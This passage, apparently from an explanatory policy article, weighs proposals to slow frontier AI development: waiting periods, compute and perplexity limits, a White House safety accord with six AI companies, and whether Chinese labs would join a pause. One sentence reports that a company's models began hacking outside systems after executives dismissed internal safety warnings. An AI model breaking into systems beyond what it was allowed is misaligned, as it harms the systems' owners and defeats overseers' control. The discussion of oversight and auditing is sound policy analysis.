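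The AI Futures Project welcomed much of this but wants to go further. Lifland reports that, in the project's modeling, a 60-to-90-day waiting period would delay full automation of AI research by about two months and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. The project prefers a limit on the computing power that labs may use for AI research, and most of all it wants an immediate pause to give negotiators time.

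OpenAI has offered a different starting point, Pachocki's perplexity figures. A shared limit based on them would restrict how fast base models improve, rather than how soon a lab may use them. If labs agreed to return to the rate of improvement that OpenAI recorded before February 2026, gains that now take one year would take about seven. Kaplan objects that perplexity misses reinforcement learning. If so, a lab could keep to the limit and move its effort to that later stage of training. A waiting period covers any significant gain in capability, however the lab achieved it, but somebody has to decide which gains are significant. On November 30, when leaders of both companies published essays, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) described OpenAI as echoing the calls for guardrails.

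### The White House accord

The open letter came from employees, but the companies themselves signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. The signatories were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a one-page pact that calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. President Trump called it "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution.

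The safety accord that Trump signed with six AI companies, none of them Chinese, creates only a moral obligation. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, calls it voluntary, and Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. The accord refers only vaguely to future "laws or regulations". Basu describes it as covering how companies check their work, without limiting how fast they go.

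Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as complete. On the same day, according to Basu, The New York Times reported that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Better internal controls don't help if executives can ignore what they reveal, so it matters whether the outside evaluators can report problems to anyone besides those executives.

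Karpf objects to leaving the matter to the companies at all. He thinks a handful of largely unregulated firms competing for customers and investors are likely to produce the worst outcomes, and that regulation could change what is profitable. The accord at least gives lawmakers something to build on, because once six companies have accepted outside evaluators in principle, they will find it awkward to argue that the idea is unworkable.

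### Would the others stop?

The most common objection to restraint is that someone else would keep going. Decker raises this objection about trailing companies, and others raise it about China. The two cases differ because the US government could force an American lab to stop if Congress gave it the power. The White House accord and the June order against Anthropic's models suggest that the largest American companies will do what Washington asks, but the government has not yet decided that it wants to slow them down.

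Musk's support for Amodei's first essay is weak evidence that less careful labs would cooperate. A lab gives up nothing by supporting a slowdown until it begins, and xAI, which is behind, might welcome a rule that held the leaders back. Several labs have retreated from earlier promises to pause on their own, which is evidence against cooperation, though it is stronger evidence about how labs act alone than about whether they would obey a common rule. A company that abandons its promise to pause because its rivals never made one might still pause if they all had to.

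The US government can't give orders to Chinese labs. Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of them, so a long pause by the United States alone could use up the whole lead. It would also leave less time to pause later, when a pause might be more useful.

A slowdown may shrink the American lead by less than it seems. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, argue that an American slowdown would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from and less advanced methods to steal. Suppose American labs are nine months ahead and stop for six. If Chinese labs keep up their old pace, the lead shrinks to three months. If half of their progress depends on copying American work and they slow to half their old pace, they gain only three months, and the lead is still six. Nobody has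 measured how much of their progress depends on copying, and that share would probably fall the longer a pause lasted, as Chinese labs learned to do more of the work themselves.

American officials can also restrict China's supply of chips. Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei that the United States has other ways to hold China back, and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. If China's government were determined to race whatever the United States offered, Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project would have the United States restart development as slowly as it could without losing, and try to slow China by other means.

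We don't know whether China would agree to a mutual pause, because the United States hasn't seriously offered one. The two governments have begun to talk about accidents, and in his second essay Amodei praised the White House's steps toward an incident-reporting hotline between them. A hotline would let one side warn the other when something went wrong, but enforcing the kind of pause Alexander has in mind would also require inspectors to tell whether a data center was training a new model or only running an old one.
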